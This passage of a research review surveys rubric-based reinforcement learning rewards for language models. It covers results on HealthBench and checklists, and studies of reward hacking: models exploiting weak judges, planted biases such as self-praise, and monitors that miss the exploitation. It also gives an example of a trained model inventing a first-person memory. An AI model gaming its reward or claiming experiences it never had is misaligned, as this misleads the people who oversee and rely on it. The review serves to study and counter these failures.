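| Generic rubric | Four criteria for every prompt: correct, complete, concise, useful | Unweighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts |
| Summed rubric | The criteria for that prompt | Weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts |
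| Judge-summed rubric | The criteria for that prompt, with their labels | Judge gives 1 to 10 |

If the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, the summed rubric needs about 120 verdicts per prompt at every training step (16 responses times an average of 7.5 criteria), while the judge-summed rubric needs 16 ratings, one per response.

The judge-summed rubric did best overall. Compared with the plain rating, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%, both in relative terms. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle. A judge that forms its own overall rating can also ignore a pitfall criterion with the wrong sign, which a formula can't do.

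The generic rubric did worse than the rubrics for individual prompts. "Contains correct information" requires the judge to know that 780 is a dangerous dose, while the specific rubric gives the answer as about 150. The generic and summed rubrics both add up verdicts, so the difference comes mainly from the criteria, though the generic rubric was also shorter and had equal weights.

### What the references and the rubrics each contributed

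In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. For all the rubric rewards in this experiment, the judge combined the criteria into a single score.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
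| Rubrics by HealthBench's physicians | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, from reference answers | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the plain rating, and a rubric alone added 8.1. Using both added 12.0, less than the sum of the two, probably because they supply much of the same information. When a good reference answer exists, adding a rubric therefore gains about 4 points. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the reference rating, but the table shows a gap of 0.3 points.

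A gap that small is well within the noise. Another table in the same paper gives 37.2% for what appears to be the same method that scored 35.9% here, so results can probably vary by more than a point between runs. The lead of model-written rubrics over physician-written ones is also too small to count, but it is useful to know that the two scored similarly, since physicians' criteria cost far more.

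Further tests changed one part of the method at a time:

- **Labels and pitfalls.** Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Pitfalls with the wrong sign could also explain why they didn't help.
- **The rubric's author.** Without reference answers, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and those by five other models led to scores from 31.1% to 32.7%. Rubrics by Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model reached 31.9%, so a much stronger author helped only a little.
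- **The judge.** With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. Rubrics never did worse, but the size of the gain didn't follow the size of the judge.

### Training on checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) presents reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, Qwen2.5-72B read responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and turned the list into weighted yes-or-no questions. The researchers also added one question to every checklist, about whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. In early runs without it, the model being trained sometimes wrote an overview of a response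 instead of the response itself.

The judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such scores. When a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, the method averages the program's result with the judge's.

Unlike in GRPO, the model writes its responses before training starts, two for each instruction. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference on any single item, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. Because the model writes no new responses during training, it can't keep searching for ways to raise the judge's scores, but it also can't learn from its own improved responses.

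The table compares training signals for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are general chat tests.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
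| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they share a judge and nearly the same prompt. The checklist did better on all five tests. But the paper's title is too broad, because the Skywork reward model did better on both chat tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

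Reward models were also better than the checklists at picking the preferred response on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. ArmoRM was right on 96.9% of ordinary chat pairs and the checklists on 90.0%. On safety pairs, Skywork was right on 93.0% and the checklists on 71.4%. Accuracy at ranking pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a signal will train a model.

The source of the checklists also mattered. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them from the instruction, without sample responses, the trained model scored 69.5 on IFEval, lower than before training. Grading took about 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours and gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent ones on FollowBench.

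### Rubric anchors

Huang and colleagues, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, applied rubric rewards to writing and emotional conversation. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, some for a whole dataset, some for a type of task and some for a single prompt. With about 5,000 training samples, they raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B on seven tests from 65.3 to 70.5. DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times its size, scored 68.1. More than a third of the total gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing, and without it the average gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9.

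Training on strict instructions and creative writing together often lowered performance, which Huang and colleagues call a seesaw effect. They therefore trained in two stages, first on instructions that programs and fixed rubrics can check, then on creative and social tasks. They also use more than a weighted sum to combine scores. Failing a critical criterion can cancel the whole reward, and improvement on a criterion counts for less once the response already does well on it. They added some of these rules because the model had learned to exploit particular criteria, which the next section discusses.

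One rubric used to train a model rewards a plain narrative voice, concrete physical detail, and wisdom from lived experience. Asked "When in your life have you felt the most alive?", the trained model told a first-person story about a mountain. The story fits the rubric, but the model has never climbed a mountain, and no criterion covers whether a claimed memory is true.

### Showing the trained model its rubric

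In most of these methods, the trained model learns about the rubric only through the reward. Some work from 2026 shows the model a rubric before it answers. If every response would otherwise fail a criterion such as "asks about other symptoms", showing the model that criterion will probably lead some responses to meet it, and the reward can then reinforce them.

In the Writer-R1 system, described earlier, Zhao and colleagues give the writer the same rubric that determines its reward. After training, a separate small model writes a rubric for each new request, so the user doesn't have to. The 4-billion-parameter writer's score on WritingBench rose from 0.681 to 0.863, compared with 0.788 for the 32-billion-parameter model that had produced its training examples and judged its responses. The larger model was presumably tested without a rubric in its prompt, so part of the small writer's lead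 may come from better instructions.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model being trained write its own rubric before it answers. The reward has three parts: how well the answer meets a rubric from an existing dataset (weight 0.3), how well it meets the model's own rubric (0.5), and whether the output has the right format (0.2). The format part peaks at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen, so the model can't earn an easy reward by writing one trivial criterion.

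On three tests of instruction following, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.9 with this method and 54.0 with ordinary rubric rewards. A model rewarded only for meeting its own criteria averaged 57.2, and one rewarded only on the dataset's rubrics averaged 56.8. Self-reward apparently taught the model to follow its criteria more closely, but the criteria got worse. When Yu, Xu and colleagues used each model's rubrics to guide a separate judge, the judge was 68.1% accurate with the self-rewarded model's rubrics, 71.3% with the untrained model's, and 74.6% with those of the model trained on the dataset's rubrics.

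The rubric can also show what the model is ready to learn. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares responses written with and without the rubric in the prompt. If the model meets a criterion only when the rubric is in the prompt, it has the ability but doesn't use it by default, and training can concentrate on that criterion. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they test and emphasizes the weaker abilities during training. It reports gains of up to 7.4 points over the starting model on scientific questions.

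In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give the judge background material that the trained model never sees, so the model has to produce the content itself.

### More robust rewards

A judge's mistakes add noise when it evaluates a fixed set of responses, but Yu, Wang and colleagues warn that in training, a consistent mistake gives the model an incentive to exploit it. Their team at Huawei trains models to answer questions about images and has a program check as many criteria as possible. If a criterion concerns the time shown on a clock, a language model finds the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model isn't shown the correct time, because it might copy that instead of reading the response. For criteria that need judgment, the judge isn't shown the image, because it might work out the answer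 itself and credit the response with it.

They also stretch scores within each group. If three responses transcribe a document with accuracies of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98, all above the pass threshold, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A response then gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Together these rules can be severe, since a response with 0.92 on two essential criteria would count as partly meeting both and get no reward if other responses in the group did better.

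With each of three training sets, the method raised the average over 15 tests, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2, compared with rewarding only the final answer. The gains are small, but final answers in this field are often checkable, so rewarding them alone was already a strong method.

Other teams combine the rubric with different signals. Weng and colleagues average a rubric score, a holistic rating and the share of program checks that the response passes, and they reduce the weight of the holistic rating as training goes on. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone. Training four models this way raised their averages on five tests by 4.7 to 8.7 points. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the rubric provides half of the reward, format and citations 20% each, and search use 10%.

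Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the points with a model from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that a response of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $i$ is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

where $b_i$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A criterion then counts in proportion to $a_i$, whatever number of points its author chose. If good and bad answers about chest pain are equally polite, politeness has an $a_i$ near zero and hardly affects the reward.

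A network predicts both numbers from the text of the criterion, so the system can also skip uninformative criteria and make fewer judge calls. However, a rare but serious fault may get little weight because it has little connection with general quality. Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate the same underlying quality, which would exclude many safety criteria.

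### What laboratories disclose

Public detail about rubric rewards comes mostly from papers on small and medium-sized models, such as the ones above. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training uses "rubric-guided, generative, and programmatic reward signals". The phrase doesn't establish which company uses which of the three kinds of reward, or for how much of its training.

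Huang and colleagues describe their method in more detail than most, including their training stages, their aggregation rules and some full rubrics, and they released the trained model. Their training samples came from a private collection of more than 900,000, so outsiders can't repeat the work exactly. OpenAI's account of Rule-Based Rewards, described earlier, covers only safety. Outsiders usually can't find out which criteria shaped a commercial model's medical advice or writing style, even though the developer could publish them much more easily than it could explain a reward model.

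### Testing rubric-trained models with rubrics

*RubricHub* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, after training with about 110,000 generated rubrics, scored higher on HealthBench than GPT-5. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the model may have learned to write answers that do well on any rubric, covering every point a physician might list in words a judge will recognise, without giving better advice. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing, so their model could also have learned that judge's preferences.

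One of their own results counts against the simplest version of the objection. The physicians' rubrics for the training prompts include criteria that recur in the test. If the model were only learning what HealthBench rewards, training on those rubrics should have produced the best score, but training on model-written ones did at least as well. The model may still have learned the general style that rubrics favour.

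The multiple-choice results on GPQA-Diamond are better evidence, because neither a rubric nor the training judge decides which option is right. They support a limited claim, for three reasons:

- The gain is small. If the model trained on plain ratings answered 35% of the questions correctly, a 7% relative gain would be about 2.5 points, or five of the 198 questions. Gunjal and colleagues ran the test ten times with the options in different orders, which removes the effect of the order but doesn't add any questions.
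- The science rubrics often contain the right answer. In one example, an essential criterion requires the response to state that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. This reward is close to an ordinary answer check, so better exam results are what one would expect.
- The exam tested the models trained on science prompts. The HealthBench gains came from models trained on medical prompts, for which there was no exam.

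The results show that rubric rewards can improve a model's knowledge or reasoning on questions with definite answers, but not that a higher HealthBench score means better advice.

IFEval offers another check, because a program decides whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. The table compares it with a test from the same study that a model judge grades:

| Study | IFEval, before and after | Test with a model judge, before and after |
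|---|---|---|
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | 72.5 → 72.6 | InFoBench: 78.1 → 84.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 83.6 → 81.7 | WritingBench: 75.7 → 80.1 |
| Weng and colleagues (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 85.4 → 87.5 | WritingBench: 74.4 → 79.2 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | 61.0 → 65.6 | InFoBench: 79.6 → 83.2 |

In three of the four studies, the gain was larger on the test with a model judge, which is consistent with the objection. Weng and colleagues also included program checks in their reward, which probably helped on IFEval. But the tests measure different abilities, and there is no reason to expect writing rubrics to improve a model's handling of word limits. Huang and colleagues' model lost points on IFEval but gained 4.5 and 6.1 points on two other tests of instruction following.

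Rubric scores may also rise because answers get longer, since a longer answer can cover more criteria. To discourage this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts reducing the reward once a response passes 4,096 tokens. In a small experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch with 402 prompts, however, the model's average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its responses became a third shorter. They had used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the true gain is probably smaller.

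Human graders who don't see the rubric would answer the objection most directly. In their study of writing, Zhao and colleagues used four human experts and four model judges, and report that the improvement did not depend on who graded it. Gunjal and colleagues did not have physicians compare their models' medical advice before and after training. That comparison would address the objection better than another rubric-based benchmark.

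## How training exploits rubric rewards

A rubric reward can rise while the answers get worse, through either judge errors or rubric gaps. In a judge error, the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In a rubric gap, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters. For example, it is a judge error to credit an answer to the chest-pain question with asking about other symptoms when it only says that "other symptoms can accompany a heart attack". A more careful judge would avoid this error. The harmful dose of medicine from the first section falls in a rubric gap, so even a perfect judge that keeps to the rubric can't deduct anything for it.

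Both failures have appeared in ordinary training projects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier projects, including Huang and colleagues' rubric anchors, whose reports mention length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone. Such reports don't show clearly how much of the rise in reward was real improvement. Experiments in 2026 tried to separate real improvement from the rest of the rise.

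### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They did two training runs for each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run.

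A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its verdicts did not affect training. On answers by the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and most of its mistakes came from giving credit when the panel did not.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared the verdicts on 300 test prompts with those from the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

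$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

The chest-pain rubric has three positive criteria. At step 100, the judge credits only the emergency call (5 points). At step 125, it also credits the question about symptoms (3 points) and the explanation of urgency (2 points). The panel accepts the explanation but unanimously rejects the question, so 3 of the 5 newly credited points are wrong and the exploitation rate is 0.6. The emergency call doesn't count because the model had already earned it. If even one panel judge had accepted the question, the rate would be 0.

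| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most new credits at the end of training were ones that no judge on the panel would have given. Larger models did no better. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

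Harder criteria probably don't explain the rising rate, because the rate didn't rise under the strong judge. Late in training, the judge already credits the criteria that the model can really meet, so new credits increasingly come from harder ones, where mistakes are more likely. This should have raised the rate under the strong judge too.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's HealthBench score also rose and then fell, from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200 and 0.277 at step 450, a loss of about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). With the strong judge, its HealthBench score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

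The panel is also made up of models, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a stronger reference, not as the truth. They compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The panel's members had a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 and the strong training judge had 80. The weak judge was only about five points behind them, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

Each panel judge also agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of criteria, so the judges probably share some mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call the exploitation rate a lower bound because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three panel judges reject it. But the rate is a lower bound only if those unanimous rejections are right, and some are presumably wrong. The difference between the weak and strong judges' rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

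### Three recurring judge errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations of the training judge and the panel and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed. The sentences fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to the chest-pain question:

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
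|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound requirement | 36.0% | Tells the user to call emergency services and not to drive | "Call an ambulance now" |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why minutes matter | "Call an ambulance immediately" |
| Accepting a related point for the exact one | 29.4% | Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | A general remark that heart attacks have many symptoms |

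The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model produced more and more answers that triggered the judge's existing mistakes, and apparently didn't discover new ways to exploit the judge. Since one model described all the failures and a smaller one sorted them, some of this uniformity may come from the sorting.

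Responses that met only one half of a two-part criterion accounted for 32.9% of all cases. Rubric authors can prevent much of this by splitting compound criteria, which is also the standard fix for the non-atomic criteria described earlier. The other two errors are harder to prevent through rubric wording, because nearly any criterion has a vaguer version that a hurried judge might accept instead.

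### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

The strong judge's medical run is a test of rubric gaps, because judge errors were fairly rare there. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In the paper's cross-tabulation, which leaves out ties and gives slightly different shares, the judges preferred the trained model with the rubrics and the untrained model without them on 304 of 432 prompts.

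Without the rubrics, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had nearly tripled the length of the answers, from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

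The judges working without the rubrics still had guidance. Their prompt defines the five qualities and says that a response listing many items but getting several wrong should score lower than a shorter, accurate one, which describes the trained model's habit almost exactly. In effect, the comparison was between a fixed rubric of general qualities and instance-specific rubrics about content. A different fixed rubric that didn't mention conciseness might have produced a smaller gap. The comparison shows that the same three models reversed their verdict when the list of criteria changed, but it included no human graders, so it doesn't establish that patients or physicians would prefer the shorter answers.

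The run also bears on whether a higher HealthBench score means better advice. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench prompts from 0.212 to 0.308. Among the prompts that had a clear winner both with and without HealthBench's rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when it didn't.

### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the structure of the rubrics is to blame. A model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge must check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of something such as errors or invented details, held 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified.

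| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids specific content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

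The imbalance arises because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be wrong, padded or beside the point. Disclaimers improved the most, probably because a model can add the same sentence to every answer, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

Changing the weights might not be enough. Overall, the share of presence criteria met rose by 14.9 points, and the share of absence criteria met fell by 2.0. If each group had carried half the weight, the trained model's answers would still have scored about 6.5 points higher than the untrained model's. The decline that the panel saw barely showed up in the absence criteria. The share of answers passing the error criteria rose slightly, even as the panel's rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85.

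A likely reason is that these criteria are yes-or-no questions. An answer with one false claim fails "contains no medically incorrect statements", and so does an answer with six. Before training, answers failed about 64% of these criteria, and further errors could not lower their scores on the criteria they had already failed. Deducting points for each false claim would avoid this problem, but the judge would have to find them all.

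The evidence on causes is correlational. As answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria during training, they also tended to become longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with presence criteria, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. Testing whether the presence criteria caused this would require training the same model with altered rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much of any difference comes from chance in training.

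Training with a stronger judge still reduced the decline in quality. In GPT-5.4's ratings without rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

### Planting a bias on purpose

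In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's preferences the model is exploiting or when it began. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities built an environment, called CHERRL, in which they know both. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a feature that the researchers chose, and adds a bonus if it does:

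$$\text{reward} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a rubric score of 0.4 gets 0.9 if it contains self-praise, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without it. The model is trained only on the total, but the researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately.

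One experiment used four planted preferences: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. Each run trained Qwen3-4B with one of these preferences on one of two tasks, instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) or HealthBench. The model exploited the bonus for the preferred feature in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare in ordinary answers for the model to come across it.

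The table gives the step at which exploitation began, which Wang and colleagues define as when the bonus and the planted feature had both become common. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.54. The last column gives a detection agent's estimate.

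| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

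Models exploited features early if they already tended to appear in good answers, and late if they appeared mostly in bad ones. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the model soon produces it often enough for the bonus to take effect. Six runs is a small sample, but the result held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 and to 1.0. The pattern suggests that a short test run may miss the biases that models take longest to exploit.

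Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread within about 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger model might not have that difficulty.

The models that exploited a planted preference also performed worse than the model trained without one. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained without a planted preference scored 33.3, and the three that exploited one scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training with a planted preference for self-praise lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1. The other two planted preferences left the model slightly better than before training, but below the 47.4 it reached when trained without one. However, a bonus of 0.5 is large, and real judges' biases are subtler and come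 mixed together. CHERRL shows how exploitation develops but doesn't measure how common it is.

The detection agent receives the training step, prompt, answer, total score and rubric, but not the clean score or which preference was planted. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it started. Its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. The three-part format accounted for 82 of those steps, and it emerged so gradually that any starting step from 301 to 443 is defensible.

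A general coding agent that used the same model was off by 198 steps. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed checkpoints and judged each one separately, missed the problem in all three HealthBench runs. A blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless, and a monitor has to compare answers over time to notice that every answer now has one. The model exploited a bonus in all six of these runs, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without exploitation.

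### What the remedies can reach

The proposed remedies act at different times and on different failures:

| Remedy | When it acts | Extra cost | Judge errors | Rubric gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Every training step | More expensive verdicts | Fewer | No effect |
| Stopping signal | At checkpoints | Extra answers, but no judge | Stops before they accumulate | No effect |
| Rubric Dropout | Every training step | Almost none | Somewhat fewer | No effect |
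| Repair before training | Once per prompt | Several rounds of model calls | Fewer, if criteria become more precise | Fills those that it finds |
| Updating during training | Repeatedly | New comparisons and criteria | Fewer, if criteria become more precise | Fills those that it finds |

Researchers tested them with different models, prompts and judges, so the sizes of the gains can't rank them.

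The strongest evidence is for using better judges. In medicine, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B kept the exploitation rate near 20% and raised the final HealthBench score from 0.277 to 0.316. A developer choosing a judge should consider how often it wrongly gives credit, as well as its overall agreement. GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel on 91% of medical criteria, almost as many as GPT-OSS-120B, but it wrongly credited 7.7% of them, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

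### Knowing when to stop

If the training judge's score keeps rising after quality has peaked, a developer needs another signal. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which requires no judge. At each checkpoint, the trained model sees the prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate how likely the model would have been to write those same answers without seeing the rubric:

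$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{prompt and rubric}}\big)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it. Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target, because even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when shown the medical rubrics. Training without showing the rubric never raised its score above about 0.38.

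In each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training, but the training judge's score did not indicate that training should stop.

Stopping on time helped modestly. Across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score compared with the best checkpoint, while choosing a checkpoint by the training judge's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Changing the judge mattered more, since the weak-judge run scored 0.293 on HealthBench even at its best checkpoint.

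The signal also can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover, because its target is an answer that follows the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the model kept moving closer to that target until the end, so a developer relying on the signal would have continued training. By then, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

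Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Dropout* that a model can learn to exploit a rubric that stays the same throughout training. If "well organised" earns points at every step and on every prompt, a model can collect those points by opening each answer with a tidy summary, whatever the answer contains. Their method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all the answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric so that their scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

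On average, dropout doesn't change which answer wins. It makes narrow leads less dependable. If training drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the lead of one answer over another has a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the two verdicts on criterion $k$. Suppose an answer leads by 4 points and half of the criteria are dropped. If the whole lead comes from one 4-point criterion, the lead is 4 at some steps and 0 at others, with a standard deviation of 2. If it comes from four 1-point criteria, the average lead is still 2 but the standard deviation is only 1. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broadly better answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established mechanism.

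One study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also graded the models on HealthBench's hard subset and on ResearchQA. Without dropout, Claude's HealthBench score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. By late in the science run, every answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

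The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600:

| Model | Test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

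The gains on ResearchQA are fairly convincing for the largest model, where both dropout rates raised the score by more than 6 points. The medical gains are not convincing, because none is larger than the difference between two runs of the same setting. When the researchers repeated the medical run of the 4B model with half of the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1, which eliminated the 3-point gain in the table.

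Dropout also barely raised the 8B model's best HealthBench score, which was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half of the criteria dropped. The method mainly slows the decline afterwards, so it is less useful to a developer who can tell when to stop training. Judge errors remained common. With dropout, GPT-4o-mini still credited 37% of the HealthBench criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, compared with 40% without it.

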